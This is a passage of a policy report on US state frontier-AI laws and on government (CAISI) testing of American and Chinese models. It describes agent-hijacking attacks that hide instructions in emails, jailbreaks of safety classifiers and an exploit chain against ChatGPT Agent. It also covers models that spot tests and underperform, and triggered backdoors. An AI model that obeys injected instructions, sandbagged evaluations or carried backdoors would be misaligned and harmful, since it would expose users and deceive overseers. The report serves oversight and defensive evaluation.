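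### State laws that require disclosure or audits

While federal officials tried to discourage state AI laws, three states passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on disclosure, and Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that all three follow the same basic template.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main disclosures by large developers | Outside check |
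|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Safety framework; critical safety incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; registration open | Safety framework; report on each new or substantially changed model; summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit; a new research center will help the state review frameworks |
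| Illinois SB 315 | Most duties begin on January 1, 2027; audits begin on January 1, 2028 | Largely modeled on the California and New York laws | Annual compliance audit by an independent third party |

New York's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirement. The heaviest obligations fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. These companies must publish a framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether to deploy a model, use outside evaluators and protect model weights. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. A report that covers only released models would miss dangers that can arise before release, such as theft of the model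 or bad behavior inside the company.

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the 72-hour reporting period begins when a company determines, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other technology laws, as Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports.

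One reason New York's legislators gave for their law is that collective safety depends in part on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks of their models. This reason appears in the bill containing the law's final version, which the New York State Senate published. The White House left it out of the plan, which concentrates on what adversaries might do rather than on developers' conduct.

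Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law's main innovation is an audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts with earlier laws' reliance on companies' own documents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it a compliance audit, so the auditor will check whether the company has met its obligations under the law. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon is a different task and would require the kind of expertise that CAISI and the Energy Department are supposed to provide.

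The three laws restored part of what Trump removed when he revoked Biden's executive order. Large developers must again tell a government about serious risks, but they now report to a state, and much of the information is public.

### Whether the two halves conflict

The White House believed that American models might soon help people make weapons, but it left their release to developers and discouraged states from regulating them. A defender of the plan could reconcile these seemingly contradictory positions by arguing that testing makes light regulation reasonable. Legislators who regulate a technology before they understand it may write costly rules that miss the real dangers. If experts test new models as they appear, the government can wait to see which dangers are real and write narrow rules when it needs them. Companies may also be more open with testers who cannot punish them.

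I think this reply works for most of the plan's federal deregulation. A government can remove a badly written rule and still test models for hacking skills. Neither editing the NIST framework nor reviewing old FTC cases stops CAISI from doing its work.

The reply is weaker on acting on what the testers find. The plan does not oblige developers to cooperate or agencies to respond, and Congress is slow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 2026 debate at which Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, expected some progress but doubted that any law would be comprehensive. Trump returned to government access to models in Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. But if officials wait for evidence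 before regulating, someone must be able to regulate quickly once it arrives, and states have been quicker than Congress.

State disclosure laws also supply information that a voluntary CAISI test may miss, such as incident reports that can reveal what went wrong months later. The White House's opposition to Fiefia's bill is the best evidence for the charge of contradiction, because the bill relied mostly on disclosure, and its safety plans and incident reports would have added to what the government knew. The letter does not prove that the White House opposes all disclosure, since the bill also dealt with child protection and whistleblower lawsuits.

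Trump's main objection to state laws was the cost of complying with many different ones. Schruers made the same argument at the debate and said that inconsistent rules would hurt smaller businesses most. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

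The cost argument is much less persuasive for frontier models. Most of the 131 laws have nothing to do with them, and the three relevant ones share a template and put their heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. A company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours can send California a similar report well within its 15-day deadline. Complying with the differences is a nuisance, but large developers can afford it, and a startup is unlikely to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

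A better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state borders and no state has the federal government's knowledge of weapons. Fiefia himself said at the debate that the federal government should deal with such risks, and that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. The FRONTIER Act would at least give developers one set of compulsory audits and reports in exchange for limits on state law. That bargain is defensible, but trying to remove the state laws before Congress has passed a replacement is not, because it would leave the public relying mainly on tests that developers can decline.

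## Testing American frontier models for national security risks

The plan relies on developers to cooperate when CAISI tests their models for national security risks. When the White House published the plan, CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in 2024. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Much of what the public knows about these tests comes from the developers.

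### The agreements

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the plan. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release and carry out other research. They also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use weapons information that they could not include in an ordinary test.

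Meta was the only major American developer still without an agreement in June, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Meta had launched its Muse Spark model in April, and officials were emailing the company to press for a review of its models. Meta said publicly that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. Companies can therefore face some pressure to sign legally voluntary agreements, especially if they are the last to hold out.

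Companies have their own reasons to sign. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that outside experts help it find problems it might miss, and that partner governments bring national security expertise. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it also called for a stronger CAISI and for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, arguing that no state could fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. This was part of its case for a single national safety regime, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in federal testing as well as a technical one.

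### What developers hand over

Developers that sign an agreement may still give testers different levels of access. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they sometimes do not. Testers cannot measure a model's underlying capabilities without a version that has weaker safeguards or none.

On September 12, 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of what they had given government testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). OpenAI's most detailed list is of what it gave the UK institute to test its safeguards against biological misuse.

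| Kind of access | Anthropic, to CAISI and the UK institute | OpenAI, to the UK institute | Use to testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model | A range from completely unprotected to fully protected | Versions with certain guardrails removed | Measure the underlying skill, then work up to attacks on the full product |
| Unfinished safeguards | Early versions of its filters | Non-public prototypes | Find weaknesses before the safeguards go live |
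| Internal documents | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, safeguards reports, detailed content rules | Policy guidance on biological misuse, details of the safeguards' design | Choose promising targets instead of searching blindly |
| Signals during a test | Scores from the filters | Written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | See how close an attack came to working |
| Special settings | None listed | Some protections and account bans switched off | Study one part at a time without losing the account |

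Real attackers would have few of these advantages, as OpenAI pointed out. Some of the failures the British testers found would be much harder for an outsider to find. But a small team has only a few months to look for failures that anyone might find over the product's lifetime, including people with far more time. Generous access partly makes up for that difference.

### Who supplies the expertise

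CAISI relies on experts from other agencies, as the plan intended, because judging whether a model has given useful advice about a nerve agent takes more than knowing how language models work. A chemist would recognize a wrong answer that a programmer might find convincing.

CAISI brings these experts together in the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. NIST says that evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST did not explain which agency does what in a particular test, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, how deeply the Energy Department's weapons scientists are involved.

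Companies can also go directly to a weapons agency. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse its models for nuclear purposes. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations into acceptable and suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company already runs it on conversations with its Claude models. By the company's own assessment, early data suggested that it worked well. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it. The agency's knowledge went into a safeguard that could protect the public every day, rather than only into a test result.

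### How the tests work

In the simplest kind of test, experts write questions on a subject such as chemistry, the model answers them, and graders calculate the share it gets right. Testers can run the same questions on dozens of models and compare the scores. However, a high score shows only that the model can answer the questions correctly. A person who receives a correct answer may still lack the materials or laboratory skill to use it.

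An uplift study comes closer to measuring the danger. Testers give two groups of novices the same task, usually a harmless substitute for a dangerous one. One group can use the model, and the other has only ordinary sources, such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. If 15 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the model might have made no difference. Testers need large groups to detect a modest effect, and developers may be reluctant to allow time before a release to recruit and supervise them.

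In agent tasks, such as the computer break-in test described earlier in this report, testers give the model tools and a goal and let it work through many steps by itself. Repeated attempts matter here too, because a model that fails all 20 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That would be worrying if an attacker could run the model thousands of times. The government has a separate process for testing cyber capabilities, under a voluntary framework that the White House finalized in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

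Testers also attack the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. They look particularly for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of such requests. A useful result includes how much effort the attack took, because a jailbreak that takes an expert team several weeks to find is less alarming than one a novice could find in an afternoon. However, an expert can publish a jailbreak for novices to copy.

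### Who learns the results

Both the developer and the government learn from the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute says its work with developers is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help leading developers make their systems more secure. NIST gives similar reasons for CAISI's agreements and describes the changes developers make as "voluntary product improvements". Developers can therefore fix a problem, postpone the release or go ahead anyway, and NIST's announcement mentions no test result that would require them to wait.

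Officials can also act in other ways. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper's report does not connect the order with a CAISI test, but the order shows that developers cannot count on the government to remain only an adviser. That might make some companies more careful about what they share.

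The public learns the least about the results of this testing. In December 2024, CAISI (then the AI Safety Institute) and the British institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarized the findings in each area and linked to a detailed technical report. By November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. People outside the government have to rely on developers' accounts for much of what happened in between.

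### ChatGPT Agent, from access to fix

The most complete public account of a CAISI test concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and use a computer on behalf of its user. OpenAI described the work, which took place in July 2025, as a new kind of collaboration. CAISI had evaluated its models for more than a year, but was now looking for security flaws in a finished product. The test went as follows:

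1. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to the product, which the team used to learn how the system was put together.
2. The team later attacked the released version and found two security flaws that nobody had reported.
3. CAISI at first believed that an attacker could not exploit the flaws, because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way.
4. After more analysis, the team found a way around those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.
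5. The combined attack worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer that the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.
6. CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

At a success rate of one half, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once in seven cases out of eight if each attempt were independent.

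The third step shows that reassuring results can be misleading. If the team had run out of time at that point, it would have reported two bugs as harmless. It needed people who understood both ordinary software security and language models to see the danger. It also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. The team found them in the released version, so a government that tested models only before release could have missed them.

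OpenAI fixed the flaws quickly, but that does not prove that a voluntary system will work in harder cases. The company had strong reasons to act, because the flaws endangered its own customers and it could remove them without making the product less useful. A developer would face a harder choice if CAISI found that a profitable model was good at designing pathogens and had weak safeguards. Fixing that might mean delaying the release or blocking legitimate biology questions, and a rival might gain customers as a result. No published CAISI case yet shows what a developer does in that situation.

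### Tests of Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's safeguards against misuse include Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to spot and block jailbreaks. CAISI and the UK institute tested several versions of these classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before Anthropic deployed the models, and continued testing afterwards.

The testers found several ways to get forbidden material past the filters, mostly by disguising it or misleading the filters about it. They also built an automated system that improved a weak attack step by step into a universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses. For one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards because patching that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones. Anthropic was still using the automated system's result to improve its defenses when it published its account.

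This is stronger evidence of influence than a patch, because a company is unlikely to redesign an important safeguard just to please a government partner that cannot punish it. It also suggests that outside testers can find things that a capable company has missed. But Anthropic did not separate CAISI's findings from those of the UK institute. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research for the companies' improvements and describes the work as completed in partnership with the UK institute. It is therefore hard to judge how much CAISI would have found without British help.

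NIST also presented this work as part of carrying out the plan, although much of it had started before July 2025. Its statement cites Trump's instruction to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers, but does not mention the plan's separate action on evaluating frontier models for CBRNE risks.

### Biology and chemistry

The plan's biosecurity section only repeats its general instruction on national security evaluations, so the best way to judge progress on biology is to look at the tests themselves.

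OpenAI reported that CAISI had evaluated its models' chemical and biological capabilities, but gave no results. It described the British work in far more detail. Starting in May 2025, the UK institute looked for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's safeguards on biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. The teams met roughly once a week until OpenAI released both products.

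The British team sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering changes, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its filters. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards as a whole much stronger. Universal attacks were still possible, but they required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during development. OpenAI expected these warnings to lead it to ban a real attacker's account. A ban would be a serious obstacle, though an attacker with many accounts might last longer.

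CAISI's most visible contribution to evaluations of this kind is in chemistry. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, a benchmark (standardized test) that it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* describes it as the first from a research agreement announced in February 2025, five months before the plan. When Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, the government chose chemistry.

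DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could be used for good or harm, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about how to synthesize a protein, since the same process could produce a useful material or a harmful one.

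Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. If graders marked each answer right or wrong, a score on 600 questions would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the best models' lead is too large to be luck.

The models also judged the severity of possible misuse significantly differently from the experts. Even when a model recognized that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway. Sehwag's team had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more often in the opposite case, but found no such relationship. Answering most of these questions could be defended because many chemists have good reasons to ask them, but it's harder to defend how little a model's recognition of danger affects whether it answers.

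Sehwag said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The scores that FedScoop reports are at best an indirect measure of this, because they show how often the models were right but include no score for novices working without a model. A score of 67 percent also does not mean that a model is dangerous, since neither the plan nor Scale's published results set a score at which a developer should act. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

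DualChem is a product of the approach the White House wanted, and Fenkell said Scale could build similar tests for any other area the government chose. But DualChem is not the biological evaluation that the biosecurity section calls for. CAISI may have done more on biology in classified settings or in unpublished tests.

### Short tests and worn-out tests

The developer's release schedule limits the time for testing before release. The executive order of June 2026 asks companies to offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, which is short for an uplift study and probably too short for testers to learn an unfamiliar safeguard system well. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote in 2025 that ongoing testing finds more than a single evaluation. Anthropic had kept daily contact with the testers during critical phases. The companies' experience supports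 this view, since CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws after release and the British testers improved their attacks over several months.

A permanent partnership gives testers enough time, but they rely on the company for every prototype and document and may hesitate to embarrass it. Even a voluntary agreement that set a minimum testing period and level of access for every major model would reduce that dependence.

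Tests also become less useful over time. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a more capable model can't score much higher. DualChem's top score leaves room for improvement, but nobody can be sure for how long. Scores can also rise simply because models have learned the answers to widely available tests. Fenkell said that Scale had therefore kept DualChem's data private, so that models would not have seen the questions before. This makes it hard for independent researchers to check whether the questions are sensible or the answers correct.

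The plan's instruction to "maintain, and update as necessary" its evaluations is the right response, provided the work is funded. A test that models have mastered is still informative, since a developer can no longer argue that its model is safe because the model lacks the knowledge. Safety then depends on the safeguards, so the 2025 tests of safeguards will become more important as models improve.

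### Models that recognize tests

A model might behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. It could refuse a dangerous request in the test but accept the same request from a customer, or it could perform below its ability, so that testers underestimate it. Agent tasks are especially prone to this problem because an isolated machine with a planted security flaw may look unlike a real company's network.

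The companies' 2025 accounts and NIST's May 2026 announcement do not discuss the problem of models recognizing tests. Access to a model's reasoning would help, because a tester might see the model remark that a task looked artificial, though a model could recognize a test without writing that down. The reasoning that OpenAI shared with the British institute came from the models that monitor conversations, so it is useful for finding gaps in the monitoring but gives little evidence of whether the tested model suspected a test. Removing a model's refusals doesn't remove its ability to recognize a test.

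DualChem found that models often flagged a question as risky and then answered it, so asking a model about a request may be a poor way to predict what it will do. Testers learn more by making tests resemble real use and checking the results against the model's behavior after release.

### Selection by the tested company

Under a voluntary agreement, a company can offer the government one model for testing and withhold another, or provide a version without safeguards for one test and refuse it for the next. It can also decide what to tell the public. The September 2025 posts describe weaknesses that the companies had mostly fixed by then. A company with a serious unfixed weakness would have good reason to keep quiet, to protect its reputation and to avoid helping attackers, so the published cases are probably better than average.

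CAISI and the companies could fairly reply that developers have shared a great deal. NIST stated that the more than 40 evaluations included unreleased leading models, and Anthropic let testers see safeguards it knew were incomplete. Companies that only wanted good publicity could have offered much less. But this reply depends on trusting the parties to the agreements. CAISI could make it more convincing, without showing attackers how to break a model, by publishing whether it had access to each major model before release, for how long, and whether the version it tested had its safeguards removed.

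Testers from another government can also reduce the problem, because they might find what CAISI missed or press for access that it did not get. The UK institute did both in 2025. But in September 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute and released it only to a group of American organizations, saying that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

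A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The plan makes the same argument for testing, but the government now wants to prepare before allies have the model as well as before adversaries do. The official also said that this had been US policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that CAISI and the British both tested Anthropic's safeguards before release in 2025.

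The request is for the companies to delay British testing, and the UK institute may still get the models later. But even a short delay could matter if the American review ends just before the release date, because British testers would have little time to find a dangerous weakness while the developer could still hold the model back.

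## Testing Chinese and other foreign models

CAISI does not need an agreement to test most leading Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights. It can download a model, run it on its own servers and publish what it finds. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, some within weeks of the model's release.

### The tasks in the plan

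The plan has CAISI lead two tasks on foreign models. The first is to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The second is to assess adversaries' systems for backdoors and other risks, and to track their capabilities and adoption. The second task covers any adversary, but all five evaluations concern Chinese models.

Censorship matters most when people use a model to learn about the world. A student who asks about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests may get the Chinese Communist Party's account. A company that uses the same model to process invoices may never notice the censorship, but it would have a serious problem if an outsider could take control of the model or if the developer had planted a backdoor. A backdoor in a language model could be a behavior that appears only after a trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code until it sees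 the name of a particular defense contractor, then add a flaw that its developer knows how to exploit.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose R1 model shocked investors in January 2025 and contributed to a record one-day loss for the chipmaker Nvidia. On September 30, ten weeks after the plan came out, CAISI published its evaluation of R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss (an open-weight model) and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

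- **Capability:** The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.
- **Cost:** One American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.
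- **Hijacking:** Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions.
- **Jailbreaks:** With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- **Censorship:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives.
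- **Adoption:** Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January.

The absolute figures behind the censorship ratio are modest. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models echoed 5 percent of the talking points in English and 12 percent in Chinese, while the American models echoed 2 to 3 percent. The jailbreak result is more alarming, because a model that answers 94 percent of malicious requests has almost no working safeguard against a common jailbreaking technique.

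### How CAISI calculates the scores

To measure hijacking, CAISI gives an agent an ordinary task and hides an attacker's instruction in the data the agent will read. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarize the day's email when one message contains an instruction to send the user's two-factor login code to a stranger. The hijacking rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent follows the attacker's instruction. Ticong reports a rate of 37 percent for DeepSeek on login codes, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

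The hijacking rate depends as much on the attack as on the model. In January 2025, CAISI's staff tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time, while a new attack that CAISI developed with British testers for this model worked 81 percent of the time. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 percent on one attempt to 80 percent when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. A low rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet designed an attack for that model.

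To test for censorship, CAISI asks politically sensitive questions and checks the answers for Chinese Communist Party talking points. The 2025 test used 190 free-response questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI later defined its "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of talking points a model aligns with per question. For example, if a model answers three questions about Taiwan, each with four possible talking points, and its answers contain two, one and none of them, it scores 50, 25 and 0 percent, for an average of 25 percent. A model that repeated all four points on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest would get the same average, though its answers would read very differently.

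A score based on talking points could also miss evasion, since a model can censor a subject by saying almost nothing about it. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) examined evasion and found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52 percent of the time, and the original R1 did so 30 percent of the time. R1-0528 relied more on template responses that avoided the question and often resembled official statements. This fits CAISI's finding that R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

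*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a different method and also reports substantially more Chinese state propaganda and anti-American sentiment in R1's answers than in those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The study put 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news to both models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and human annotators scored the 7,200 answers. CAISI's basic finding on censorship therefore does not rest only on the government's own test.

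### Later evaluations

CAISI's later reports covered fewer topics than the DeepSeek evaluation, and each had a different emphasis.

| Model, developer and report date | American models compared | Capability result | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI, December 12, 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind the American leaders on agent tasks | Censorship and downloads |
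| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 1, 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cost |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai, July 8, 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Overall, similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 | Hijacking and safeguards |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI, July 23, 2026 | Leading American cyber models | Well below those models on cyber tasks, but ahead of GLM-5.2 | Willingness to help with attacks |

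#### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, against 73.5 percent for GPT-5, but beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1 percent to 91.8. CAISI called Kimi's cyber skills only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits Cybench, where the two models tied, but on CVE-Bench, another cyber test, Kimi scored 50.5 percent and V3.1 only 36.7.

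Kimi's censorship score was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September and warned against comparing these scores with the earlier ones. Few people had adopted the model. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

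#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) combined DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on nine benchmarks in five subjects into a single score, using a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Treating models as students and tasks as questions, the method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

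GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, or about a 93 percent chance on a task that V4 Pro solved half the time. Overall, CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek had reported results close to those of models only two months old.

This time the Chinese model, V4 Pro, was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. It published no security or censorship scores with this evaluation.

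#### GLM-5.2

CAISI returned to security in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), trying 31 public hijacking attacks on each model. It hid the malicious instructions in emails, calendar events or documents, chose the attack that worked best in practice runs, and measured its success in new scenarios. No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system designed new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

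The safeguards results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. CAISI also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. Capability tests therefore matter more than refusal tests for judging the risk from a determined attacker.

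#### Kimi K3

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their results a week after its release, when the weights were not yet available for download. They had time for only a preliminary assessment, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, in which models turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier and did not explain the difference.

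The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gave it access. They cautioned that their network had no defenders and that they had deliberately built in a path for the attacker.

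The plan expressed hope that the American lead would give defenders time to prepare, and these reports estimate how long that lead was. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro lagged by about eight months and GLM-5.2 by six, but that GLM-5.2's cyber skills lagged by only four.

### Disputes over the capability scores

Lambert and Brand (2025) argued in *Latest open artifacts (#15)* that CAISI's first evaluation understated DeepSeek's abilities. Most of CAISI's scores on knowledge tests were close to those DeepSeek reported, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was far lower. Lambert and Brand blamed the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, and they consider the harness as important as the model.

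CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' and attributes this to its prompts, harness and limits on computation. It gives every model the same setup to make the comparison fair. That is reasonable for ranking models but not the best way to learn what an attacker could do, since an attacker would choose the harness that worked best with their model. To learn both, CAISI would also need to test each model with the harness that suits it best.

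The eight-month gap for V4 Pro is also open to dispute. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), Brand traced much of it to three of the nine benchmarks, and the published scores support him. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on those three and by at most 7 points on each of the other six. One of the three, PortBench, is a private CAISI test, so nobody outside CAISI can check it. On another, CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the results for the rest. An index from the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months.

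In CAISI's defense, the other six benchmarks may no longer separate strong models from weaker ones, and a private test like DualChem should stay useful for longer. CAISI also said it had committed to the set of benchmarks beforehand, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. Lambert himself disagrees with Brand and thinks the closed models are further ahead. Chinese models do seem to be behind, but CAISI's estimate of eight months is less certain than a single number makes it look.

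### Hosted services, costs and downloads

In its 2026 reports, CAISI tested DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own servers rather than the companies' hosted services. Many ordinary users access these models through an app or website, where the developer may add filters, censor more heavily or keep users' data. CAISI's tests do not cover these practices, and it warned that testing the hosted services might give different results.

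The arrangement also affected the comparison of safeguards. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers provide to the public and tested GLM-5.2 without any. This makes the American models look better, but it matches what a company would get by downloading and running GLM-5.2. The comparison is less useful for someone choosing between two chatbots.

Cost comparisons depend heavily on which American model CAISI selects. In 2025, DeepSeek looked expensive compared with GPT-5 mini. In 2026, CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than V4 Pro on public tests or cost much more per token (a unit of text). The rule is sensible, but it left only GPT-5.4 mini for comparison. The prices developers charge also matter less to a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

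Another criticism, made in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025), is that CAISI's 2025 report left out DeepSeek's new V3.2. This complaint is weaker, because any evaluation that takes several weeks can miss a model released near the end.

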